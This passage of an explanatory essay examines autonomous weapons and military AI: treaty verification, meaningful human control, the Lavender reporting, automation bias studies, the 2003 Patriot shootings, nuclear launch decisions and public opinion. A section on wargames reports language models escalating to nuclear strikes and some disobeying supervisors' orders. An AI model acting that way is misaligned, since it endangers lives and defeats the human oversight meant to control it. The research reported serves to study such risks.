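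The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way round this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Each armed force would keep a record of every attack, including what the operator saw and the command they gave. It would then use a standard formula to turn the record into a short code, which it would deposit with an international body. The code would reveal nothing about the attack, but changing even one word of the record would produce a different code. If investigators later questioned a strike, the state would hand over that record, and they could check that nobody had altered it.

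This would catch a state that rewrote its records after an accusation, but not one that falsified them from the start. A record that an operator pressed "approve" also does not show that she looked at the target.

The mine treaty works without standing inspectors. Members report their stockpiles, and researchers from campaign groups check the reports against field evidence in a yearly publication, *Landmine Monitor*. Arms control can therefore do some good without strict verification. But the wreck of a drone may not show who or what chose the target, while a mine in the ground proves that somebody laid it, so states that fear a surprise attack will want better evidence.

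### Treaties without the main military powers

Løvold concludes that governments serious about legal rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. States have done this twice. In 1996 the CCW restricted landmines without banning them, so Canada invited willing governments to sign a ban the following year. In November 2006 a CCW review conference refused to open negotiations on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway then organised separate talks, and more than 90 states signed a ban in December 2008. States can also use the General Assembly, which adopted a treaty regulating the arms trade by 154 votes to 3 in 2013, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it.

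A treaty made this way could include the ban on targeting people that the CCW text lacks. But the United States, Russia and China would probably stay out, as they did with the mine and cluster munition treaties.

Even so, those treaties achieved a good deal. Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013. Clearance work and the end of some wars also contributed to that fall, and newer wars have since pushed the number up. The treaties also affected countries that never joined. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing weak demand and the political climate.

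The treaties held up much less well after Russia invaded Ukraine. Neither country had joined the ban on cluster munitions, and both have used them. The United States sent Ukraine more in 2023. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the mine treaty, which requires only six months' warning. They argued that they could not give up a weapon that Russia was free to use against them. The same objection to one-sided limits leads people to want a treaty in the first place.

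A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face this pressure from the start. By 1997 many armies thought they could manage without anti-personnel mines, but Ukraine now depends on AI-guided drones and the Pentagon is planning a command for autonomous warfare. A treaty without the main military powers might still restrain the many countries that buy their weapons abroad, and manufacturers with fewer legal customers would have less reason to develop drones that find and attack people.

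## Whether a person who approves targets is in control

Almost every proposal for limiting AI weapons depends on a human decision. Defenders of current policy rely on the commander who orders an attack, while the House bill of July 2026 and Anthropic's limits on Claude rely on a person approving each strike. But that person can approve a strike after days of an analyst's work or after a glance at a screen, and the records may look the same in both cases.

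### Two conditions for control

Campaigners and diplomats used the phrase "meaningful human control" for years before anyone worked out in detail what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave one of the first full philosophical accounts. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people are responsible for an action if their way of deciding responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose phobia stops him from going outside to help an injured stranger does not respond to reasons in the right way. A brainwashed man responds to reasons, but they are someone else's.

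Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon or targeting program as part of how its users decide, and they set two conditions for control. The "tracking" condition is that the people, software and displays together must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts behind those reasons. One way to test this is to imagine different facts, such as children at the target, and ask whether the system would detect them and whether the attack would then stop.

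A program can give the right answers and still fail this test. The philosophers cite image software trained to tell wolves from huskies. It seemed to work very well, but it was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photos, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Targeting software could also do well in trials by relying on a feature that most fighters have but some civilians share.

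The "tracing" condition requires at least one person who designs, operates or deploys the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others can rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers know their software's weaknesses but assume that commanders will allow for them, while poorly trained commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the software. Nobody meets both requirements, and if the software then causes a wrongful death, there may be a responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be held responsible.

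A person can be in the loop and still lack control, for example by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. In principle, a commander could control an autonomous weapon with nobody in the loop, if she understood it well and used it only where it would do what she intended. The philosopher Peter Asaro disagrees and wants a human decision shortly before every attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control weapons from a distance, but in 2018 they doubted that commanders understood autonomous weapons well enough to do so.

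Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and sends it into a town anyway, may meet both conditions. She would then clearly be guilty of an unlawful attack.

The theory does not specify how responsive a system has to be, or whose reasons count when a designer, a commander and a legislature disagree. The philosophers acknowledge that people will argue about both, so the conditions are hard to write into a law or a contract. They are still a good guide to what an investigator should ask.

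### One approval

Suppose a program flags a phone repairman as a probable fighter because he often changes phones and is in contact with several known fighters. A captain sees the repairman's name, a score of 87 out of 100, the location of his house and a button marked "approve".

The program does not track the difference between a fighter and a repairman, since both leave the same phone records. The captain could make up for this if she had drone video of the man's shop or a report from an informant, enough time to look at it, and the freedom to say no. If she sees only the score, she will approve the strike whether he is a fighter or a repairman, so the tracking condition fails even though she is in the loop.

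The captain may not know how often a score of 87 is wrong, and so may not meet the tracing condition. The engineer who wrote the program may know, but may never have expected anyone to use it for killing. A colonel would meet the condition if he had decided that every score above 80 should go forward for a strike, knew the error rate and accepted that he would answer for the results. He would also have had more influence than the captain over who died, but an inquiry that questioned only the person who approved the strike would miss him.

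### The reporting on Lavender

Israel's Lavender is the most notorious real case. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an article in the Israeli magazine +972, that the army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

In *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024), the sources said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The score depended on how closely a person's phone data, photos and contacts resembled those of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one point as many as 37,000 people had scores high enough to make them potential targets. Lavender's training data also included some civil defence workers, so it could have learned to treat signs of rescue work as signs of being a fighter.

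One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to make sure the target was a man. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), officers did not have to check why the machine had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence, and one source called the human role a "rubber stamp". The sources also said the army knew that about 10% of the names were wrong. Ynetnews reports that this figure came from checking a random sample. If the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants.

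The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this. It told *The Guardian* in a statement that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

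Both accounts of the time spent on each target could be partly true, because an army can require independent checks that officers skip under pressure. The accounts conflict more directly over whether Lavender predicts who is a fighter. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite later reporting by *The Washington Post* and conclude that the claim about reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong. They think the strikes reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems. Time-stamped records of each review, including rejected names, would do much to settle the dispute.

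A 20-second approval is not always careless. A pilot may release a bomb after a brief check because analysts have spent days on the target. The important question about Lavender is whether anyone did that work for each name, as the army's directives require.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the commanders may have been in control in the philosophers' sense, because they would have understood the error rate, accepted it and remained answerable for it. The objection would then be to what they accepted. Meyer reports that, according to the sources, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. That claim is hard to reconcile with the army's statement that it assesses every strike individually.

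### How an accurate program can flag mostly the wrong people

"90% accurate" can mean that 90% of the people on a list are fighters, or that the software identifies 90% of all fighters. An invented example shows how much these claims differ.

Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 people in an area are fighters. The software flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else, which is 900 fighters and 990 other people. A reviewer then removes half of the wrong flags, but also a tenth of the right ones.

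| | Fighters | Others | Share who are not fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 1,000 | 99,000 | 99% |
| After the software | 900 | 990 | 52% |
| After the review | 810 | 495 | 38% |

The software classifies almost 99% of the population correctly, yet most of the people it flags are not fighters. There are 99 other people for every fighter, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces more wrong flags than right ones. If the software wrongly flagged 10% of them, which someone might also describe as "90% accurate", it would flag 9,900 people wrongly and still only 900 correctly.

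The reviewer spares 495 people whom the software wrongly flagged, but almost two in five of the people she approves as targets are still not fighters. To cut that share to 10% while approving the same 810 fighters, she would have to catch 900 of the 990 wrong flags.

At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 1,890 flags takes 10.5 hours, so one officer could finish in a long day. At ten minutes each, it takes 315 hours, or about eight working weeks. Ten officers could finish the longer review in four days, which seems reasonable when a mistake could mean killing the wrong person. Reviewing a list of 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about three years of full-time work at ten minutes each.

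The example assumes that the reviewer catches half the mistakes, but a quick check could do that without much judgment. If half of the wrongly flagged people were women and the armed group had only male fighters, an officer who checked only each person's sex would catch half the mistakes and leave every civilian man on the list.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

A reviewer may miss mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Some people make the opposite mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew did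 not believe it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shapes of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft and parts of it hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

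After receiving advice from an AI, the people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with somewhat more knowledge and experience of AI, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People who had done well during practice also changed their answers less often.

However, changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. The curve therefore measures how much people relied on AI, and only indirectly whether they relied on it too much. The participants were also members of the public, who answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

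Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of the trials analysed and cadets in 3.9%. As a share of only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the rates were 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets.

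The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians they were compared with. The cadets' attention to the description is encouraging, but it protects them only if the description is accurate.

The two groups "rejected" correct advice at almost the same rate, in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because some of the rejections may be people keeping a correct answer that the AI had confirmed. The paper describes the trials as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant, but it counts 1,592 for the civilians and 516 for the cadets, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice.

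The experiment cannot show that West Point's training caused the cadets' better results. Nobody assigned people to the academy at random, the cadets had volunteered for the survey, and three years of public exposure to AI separated the two groups. The results also may not apply to experienced officers, or to war, which is much more stressful than answering a survey question.

Participants in both experiments also made up their own minds before they saw any advice. An officer who works through a list of flagged names sees the machine's answer first and may never form an opinion of her own. Her automation bias could easily be worse than the cadets'.

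### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot crews had much the same job as people who supervise AI weapons today, although the system did not use modern AI.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there are many more things to mistake for a missile. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode.

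The system misclassified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the battery was allowed to fire in self-defence. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

Commanders then tried to give themselves a chance to check targets before firing. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. When radar interference produced a false missile on the screen, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, a launcher fired. Its missile searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and hit the F-18.

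The precaution had put another person in the loop, but that person either didn't know or had forgotten what the order would do. The tracing condition is meant to rule out this kind of failure. An Army inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the crews in both shootings had done what the Army trained them to do. He argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode.

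Patriot also had a severe version of the problem in the invented example. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, counted 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot batteries deployed, there may have been millions of chances to misidentify an aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill someone. Automation bias was only part of the cause. The board also blamed weak communications between air defence systems and the signals that aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly, which worked very poorly.

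Automation also saved lives. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. After the second shooting, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took them out of the fight, because there is often no time to ask before a ballistic missile lands. No more ballistic missiles arrived, so the rule was never tested against one.

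### What helps a reviewer

Giving people independent information is probably the approach best supported by research. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to verify a program's output for themselves. Adding explanations of the output is a less reliable approach, because explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

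The information used to check a target has to be independent of the data the program used. An analyst who checks the phone repairman against the same phone records will probably repeat the program's mistake, but one who watches video of his shop might catch it. The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield and recommended better sharing of information between air defence systems.

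Other intelligence can also help before the software runs. Suppose analysts in the invented example could narrow the 100,000 people down to 2,000, including all 1,000 fighters. If the software's mistakes were unrelated to the analysts', it would now flag 900 fighters and only 10 people who were not fighters. Real analysts would do worse, but the gain could still be very large.

The evidence for training is fairly good, although most of it comes from experience rather than controlled trials. Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult cases and learn when the system is likely to be wrong, instead of doing the rote drills the Army had relied on. The cadets' results are consistent with his recommendation. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootings to its training, but Hawley reports that crews still made similar mistakes in later tests, especially when events did not follow the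 script.

He also doubts that people can supervise an automated weapon well for long periods, however good their training. A general described the job to the Army's researchers as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The problem is worst for crews who watch a system and rarely have to act, unlike an officer who reviews a list of names.

There is less direct evidence on whether more time helps. The aircraft experiments gave people either 10 or 7 seconds, and they changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft. Neither experiment compared 20 seconds with ten minutes. A reviewer needs time to watch a video or call another analyst, but if she has only a score, ten minutes will not help her much more than 20 seconds.

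An army can give reviewers fewer cases, and so more time for each, by requiring a higher score before the software flags anyone. Suppose the stricter setting in the invented example caught 70% of fighters and flagged 0.1% of other people. It would produce 700 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, so only 12% would be wrong even before the review. An officer would need about 133 hours to spend ten minutes on each. However, the software would miss 300 fighters instead of 100, and a commander who wants more targets may not accept that. An Israeli intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said that superiors were always pressing for more.

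Better software would make fewer mistakes, but it might also make reviewers less likely to notice them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 90 correct names in a row will find it hard to check the next one carefully.

Airport security services test their screeners by adding images of fake weapons to the X-ray pictures of real bags and recording how many the screeners notice. Armed forces could test target reviewers the same way, as long as they removed the false targets before any strike. This would show what share of mistakes the reviewers catch. No armed force appears to have published such a figure.

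## Which decisions must stay with a person

A crew with seconds to stop a missile has no time to review the target, so even strong supporters of human control rarely ask for human review before every shot. They disagree about which decisions a person must make. The answer depends partly on how bad a mistake would be, and partly on whether it is wrong for a machine to make the decision, even correctly.

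### Launching a nuclear weapon

Nearly every government that has taken a position wants a person to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. A wrong decision could kill millions of people, and nobody could reverse it. Warning systems have also been wrong. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. A programmer could have written a rule about small attacks, but only by anticipating the problem.

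Even a tiny error rate would be too high. If a program checked its sensors once a second and falsely detected an attack once in ten million checks, it would start a nuclear war about every 116 days. Designers could reduce the rate by requiring several kinds of sensor to agree. Years of peacetime use would show how often the sensors failed, but would reveal little about how the program would behave in a crisis, with real forces moving and someone jamming the satellites.

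The best argument for automating nuclear retaliation is that it would make retaliation certain. An enemy that could kill a country's leaders before they gave an order might be tempted to try. The American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that faster missiles were leaving presidents too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an AI system that would carry out responses chosen beforehand. The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, but by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision. A North Korean law of 2022 calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system, though officers could carry out the strike instead of software.

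The United States needs an automated nuclear response less than Lowther and McGiffin suggest. Its missile submarines are hard to find, so it could retaliate hours after losing its capital. A country with a few vulnerable missiles has a stronger reason to automate, but its sensors are probably worse.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. Sullivan added that nobody had feared an imminent handover to AI (The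 Star, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024). Neither side therefore gave up much by making the promise, but both are now on record.

The agreement between Biden and Xi is also narrow, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had declined to sign a non-binding declaration at the Seoul summit on military AI, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. The declaration called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. Even if that decision stays with a president, he or she could order a strike because warning software had mistakenly reported an attack. According to Fujimoto and Benz's *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the Pentagon's plan for connecting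 its forces includes integrating nuclear command and communications with a wider network that uses AI to interpret information.

France and Britain have made similar statements about nuclear weapons (Breaking Defense, 2025), and the Senate committee's draft defence bill would write a ban on AI launch decisions into American law. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (CNAS, May 2026) urged President Trump to reaffirm the 2024 commitment and have American and Chinese experts work out what it meant in practice.

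Public accounts differ on what Trump and Xi agreed about AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) compares three of them. China's official account had one line on AI, which called for the two countries to prevent its security risks and keep it "always under human control" but did not mention weapons. Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

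AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury secretary Scott Bessent as telling CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's preferred term for AI. In the same sentence he said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which is a much weaker standard. The first standard would cover even one drone's attack on one truck, while a general could meet the second by ordering an offensive and leaving the choice of every target to software.

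Neither government has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The two may also mean different things by human control. Breaking Defense reports that China has tended to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can switch it off, a definition that excludes nearly every weapon an army would want to build.

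Thorbecke calls Bessent's version "the lowest imaginable bar". That bar is very low for drones, but a nuclear launch is plainly a major military action, and requiring a human decision before one is most of what people have asked for. However, none of the three men's reported remarks mentioned nuclear weapons, so the 2024 text remains the clearer commitment. Thorbecke adds that China's leaders have a selfish reason to keep it, since they are unlikely to let machines threaten the Communist Party's control.

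### Language models in wargames

Fujimoto and Benz summarise two sets of experiments on how language models behave as national leaders in a crisis. Rivera and colleagues (2024) told five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to make military and foreign policy decisions for rival nations, while another model generated the consequences. These five models could send messages, negotiate trade deals, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated early on, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful moves were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or a nuclear strike. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Some disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

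Kenneth Payne of King's College London used more capable models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the opposing leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly.

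The 95% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what people would have done in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. It found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that changes to the scenario affected the models significantly. People and models may also behave differently when they know that nobody will die.

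These experiments matter more for the advice leaders receive than for launch control, since nobody is seriously proposing to connect a chatbot to nuclear missiles. Officers already use language models in Maven to develop possible courses of action. If a model rarely suggests backing down, a president might choose freely from a list that leaves out the safest option.

### Choosing a particular person to kill

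Suppose a program flags the phone repairman from the earlier example and sends a drone to his house without anyone's approval. One objection is that the program may be wrong about him. Two philosophical objections would apply even if the program made fewer mistakes than an intelligence officer.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the first in *Killer Robots* (2007). It concerns what Andreas Matthias had called the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper, and it runs roughly as follows:

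1. An army may fight only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. A truly autonomous weapon chooses targets in ways that its programmers and commanders cannot predict or control, so blaming them for its choices would be unfair.
3. Blaming the machine would be pointless, because nobody can punish it.
4. When such a weapon kills wrongly, then, nobody is responsible, and armies should not use it.

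Sparrow compared weapons that learn and make their own decisions to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control fully but are too young to bear the blame. He did not have guns like the Phalanx in mind.

Many critics reject the second premise. If a man lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground, we blame him even if he couldn't have predicted which child it would bite. Likewise, a commander who launches a weapon she can't predict is responsible for taking the risk. This is a good answer when she has been reckless, but it works less well when she has used a thoroughly tested weapon within its limits and it fails anyway, because she may have done nothing wrong.

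Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller dealt with that case in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) by questioning the first premise. Engineers build bridges to withstand storms up to an agreed strength. If a worse storm destroys one, there may be nobody to blame, and we don't conclude that building bridges is wrong. We do expect somebody to have set a reasonable standard. On this view, the people who decide how often a weapon may fail must answer for that decision. This seems right, but they would have to state a number, and Directive 3000.09 does not require them to.

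Others reply that the state can answer for the harm. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability. A state can do the same for a machine's mistake, and payment may help a family more than a colonel's court martial would. But the settlement took eight years and a case at the International Court of Justice, and a government that pays from taxes may not become more careful. Sparrow wanted a person to be answerable, which compensation does not achieve.

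The second argument is about dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, raised it with governments in a 2013 report, and Peter Asaro has defended a version of it. Its premises are:

1. Every person, including an enemy soldier, has a worth that others must respect even when they may lawfully kill him.
2. Respecting it requires someone to think of him as a person and judge that he has to die.
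3. Software cannot do this, because it only matches data to a pattern.
4. A death that software chooses therefore wrongs the victim, even if a human would have made the same choice.

Better software would not weaken this argument at all, unless it could somehow understand what a death means.

The usual reply to the dignity argument is that killing people with shells or mines shows them no more respect than killing them with autonomous weapons. Gunners who shell a trench 15 kilometres away never think about the individuals in it, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If dignity rules out autonomous weapons, it seems to rule out a large part of ordinary warfare. Defenders of the argument can answer that an officer decided to shell that trench at that moment, and could have held fire on seeing a white flag. But a commander who sends a drone to attack anyone carrying a weapon in a valley has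 also decided who may die. She knows less about them than the officer knows about the people in the trench, but that is a difference of degree. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, though mainly because of the civilians they kill.

The dignity argument is more convincing when software picks out an individual. The program has classified the repairman as belonging on a list based on his phone records, whereas a shell involves no assessment of the people it kills. Few people would let software pass death sentences, however accurate it was, because they would want a person to consider the evidence about the accused. An officer who approves the repairman's name after seeing only a score has not considered the evidence about him, so requiring her approval would satisfy neither argument.

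The strongest argument against requiring a human choice is that, if software reliably made fewer mistakes than people, some civilians would die because officers insisted on choosing. The repairman would presumably prefer a machine that spares him to an officer who reflects on his humanity and then kills him by mistake. Ronald Arkin and Erich Riesen could accept this argument in principle, since both make their support for autonomous weapons depend on evidence of good performance. No armed force has yet published such evidence for identifying individual fighters.

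The ICRC and many campaigners would ban all autonomous weapons that target people. The IDF, which has faced the most criticism over software that lists people as potential targets, does not defend letting the software choose whom to attack.

### Attacking military objects where there are no civilians

A drone that hunts warships in an empty stretch of sea raises far fewer problems. A warship is a lawful target because of what it is, and software can recognise it without guessing at anyone's intentions. The commander's judgment at launch will probably still be right an hour later. Requiring her to approve the attack at the last moment would mean keeping open a data link that the enemy will try to jam. Drones in Ukraine already finish their attacks after losing the link, although a pilot has usually picked the target.

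Most participants would allow such a weapon under some conditions. The ICRC would permit it within limits on area and time, the French ethics committee would call it partially autonomous, and the Pentagon could approve it under Directive 3000.09. Asaro and the House bill of July 2026 would still require a human decision. The word "objects" is slightly misleading, because a destroyer may have 300 people aboard, and anyone who fully accepts the dignity argument should worry about them too.

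A more practical reason to keep a person involved is that circumstances change. A passenger ferry may enter the area, or the crew of the targeted warship may try to surrender. In the 1980s, the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly a search pattern beyond the horizon and attack a ship it found. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that officers were reluctant to fire it without a good idea of where the enemy ship was. The Navy withdrew it in the 1990s.

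An attack can also be lawful, kill no civilians and still be a disaster. If a drone sinks a Chinese destroyer while diplomats are trying to end a standoff, it may start a war. A commander can pass up a lawful target because the political situation has changed since morning. A human decision therefore matters more in a tense peace than in a full-scale naval war, even if no civilians are nearby in either case. CNAS wants the United States and China to discuss a milder version of this problem, in which one country's autonomous ship collides with the other's. Talks could help each side tell an accident from an attack.

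### Shooting down incoming missiles

A missile flying low at 300 metres a second may come into view of a ship's radar about 25 kilometres away, which gives the crew about 80 seconds. The Phalanx gun fires only during roughly the last 1.5 kilometres, which the missile covers in five seconds. Requiring a person to approve each burst would mainly lead to more sailors being killed. If the gun works as intended, it destroys a machine and harms no one, so the dignity argument hardly applies. The captain who switched it to automatic can answer for the result.

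Almost everyone therefore accepts automatic missile defence, at least with an operator watching. The Pentagon's directive and the House bill both make exceptions for it.

The decisions most worth reserving for people are when to use automatic mode and how to keep other aircraft away, because people have time to make them. The argument for having a person decide whether to fire rests on mistakes like the Patriot shootings of 2003, but a person with ten seconds may do no better. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian commander said that the operator could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. Closing the airspace hours earlier would have helped much more. Iran had just fired missiles at American bases in Iraq and expected retaliation, but officials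 had left the airspace open to passenger flights.

### What people in nine countries think

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people about military AI, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online in January 2026, shortly before the war with Iran. Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The researchers chose uses that differed in whether the AI was directly involved in lethal force and how much it did without a person.

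| | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| **AI supports planning** | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for future air strikes |
| **AI advises a person during combat** | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack, using live data |
| **AI acts by itself** | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Runs a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units |

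In every country, people on average preferred the non-lethal uses, by a wider margin in Europe than in China and Taiwan. Support also fell as the AI did more by itself, most steeply when it used lethal force without a person. That use was the least popular of the six everywhere, but its average score fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. Most of the variation was between people in the same country, and only about 5% was between countries.

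People's general view of AI best predicted their support for military AI. Each extra point on a scale of how much they thought AI benefits society went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each point on a scale of willingness to use military force. People who thought AI riskier were also slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may fear falling behind other countries, but the survey can't confirm this.

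Survey respondents also said whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who objected on principle were no less supportive of military AI overall, but they were less supportive of the fully autonomous lethal system. Even for that system, a favourable view of AI predicted their level of support about four times as strongly as the moral objection did.

These results don't isolate the effects of lethality and autonomy, because each box in the table contains only one example and the examples differ in other ways. Safe evacuation routes might be popular because they save lives, whether a person or a machine recommends them. The fully autonomous example is a "defense system" that destroys "enemy units", which sounds more like protecting a base than hunting a man through a town, and its wording implies that the system has identified the enemy correctly.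 Jungherr and colleagues expect that people would object more strongly to an offensive weapon. The survey also didn't cover nuclear launch, named individuals or incoming missiles, so it can't show which of those decisions people think a human must make.

Survey answers about autonomous weapons depend heavily on wording. In an Ipsos poll for Stop Killer Robots, published in 2021, 61% of respondents across 28 countries opposed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Michael Horowitz found in a 2016 experiment that Americans became more willing to accept autonomous weapons when he described them as more effective or as protecting American troops. Many people evidently have no fixed view, or one that depends on what the weapon is for.

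A survey can't show whether Sparrow's premises are true or whether dignity requires a human decision. Large majorities have been wrong about moral questions before, and few respondents will have thought about whether and why a mine differs from a drone. But public opinion matters to the democratic case for oversight, because legislators who say they are limiting AI weapons on the public's behalf should know what the public wants. This survey would give them more support for restricting autonomous killing than for restricting military AI in general.

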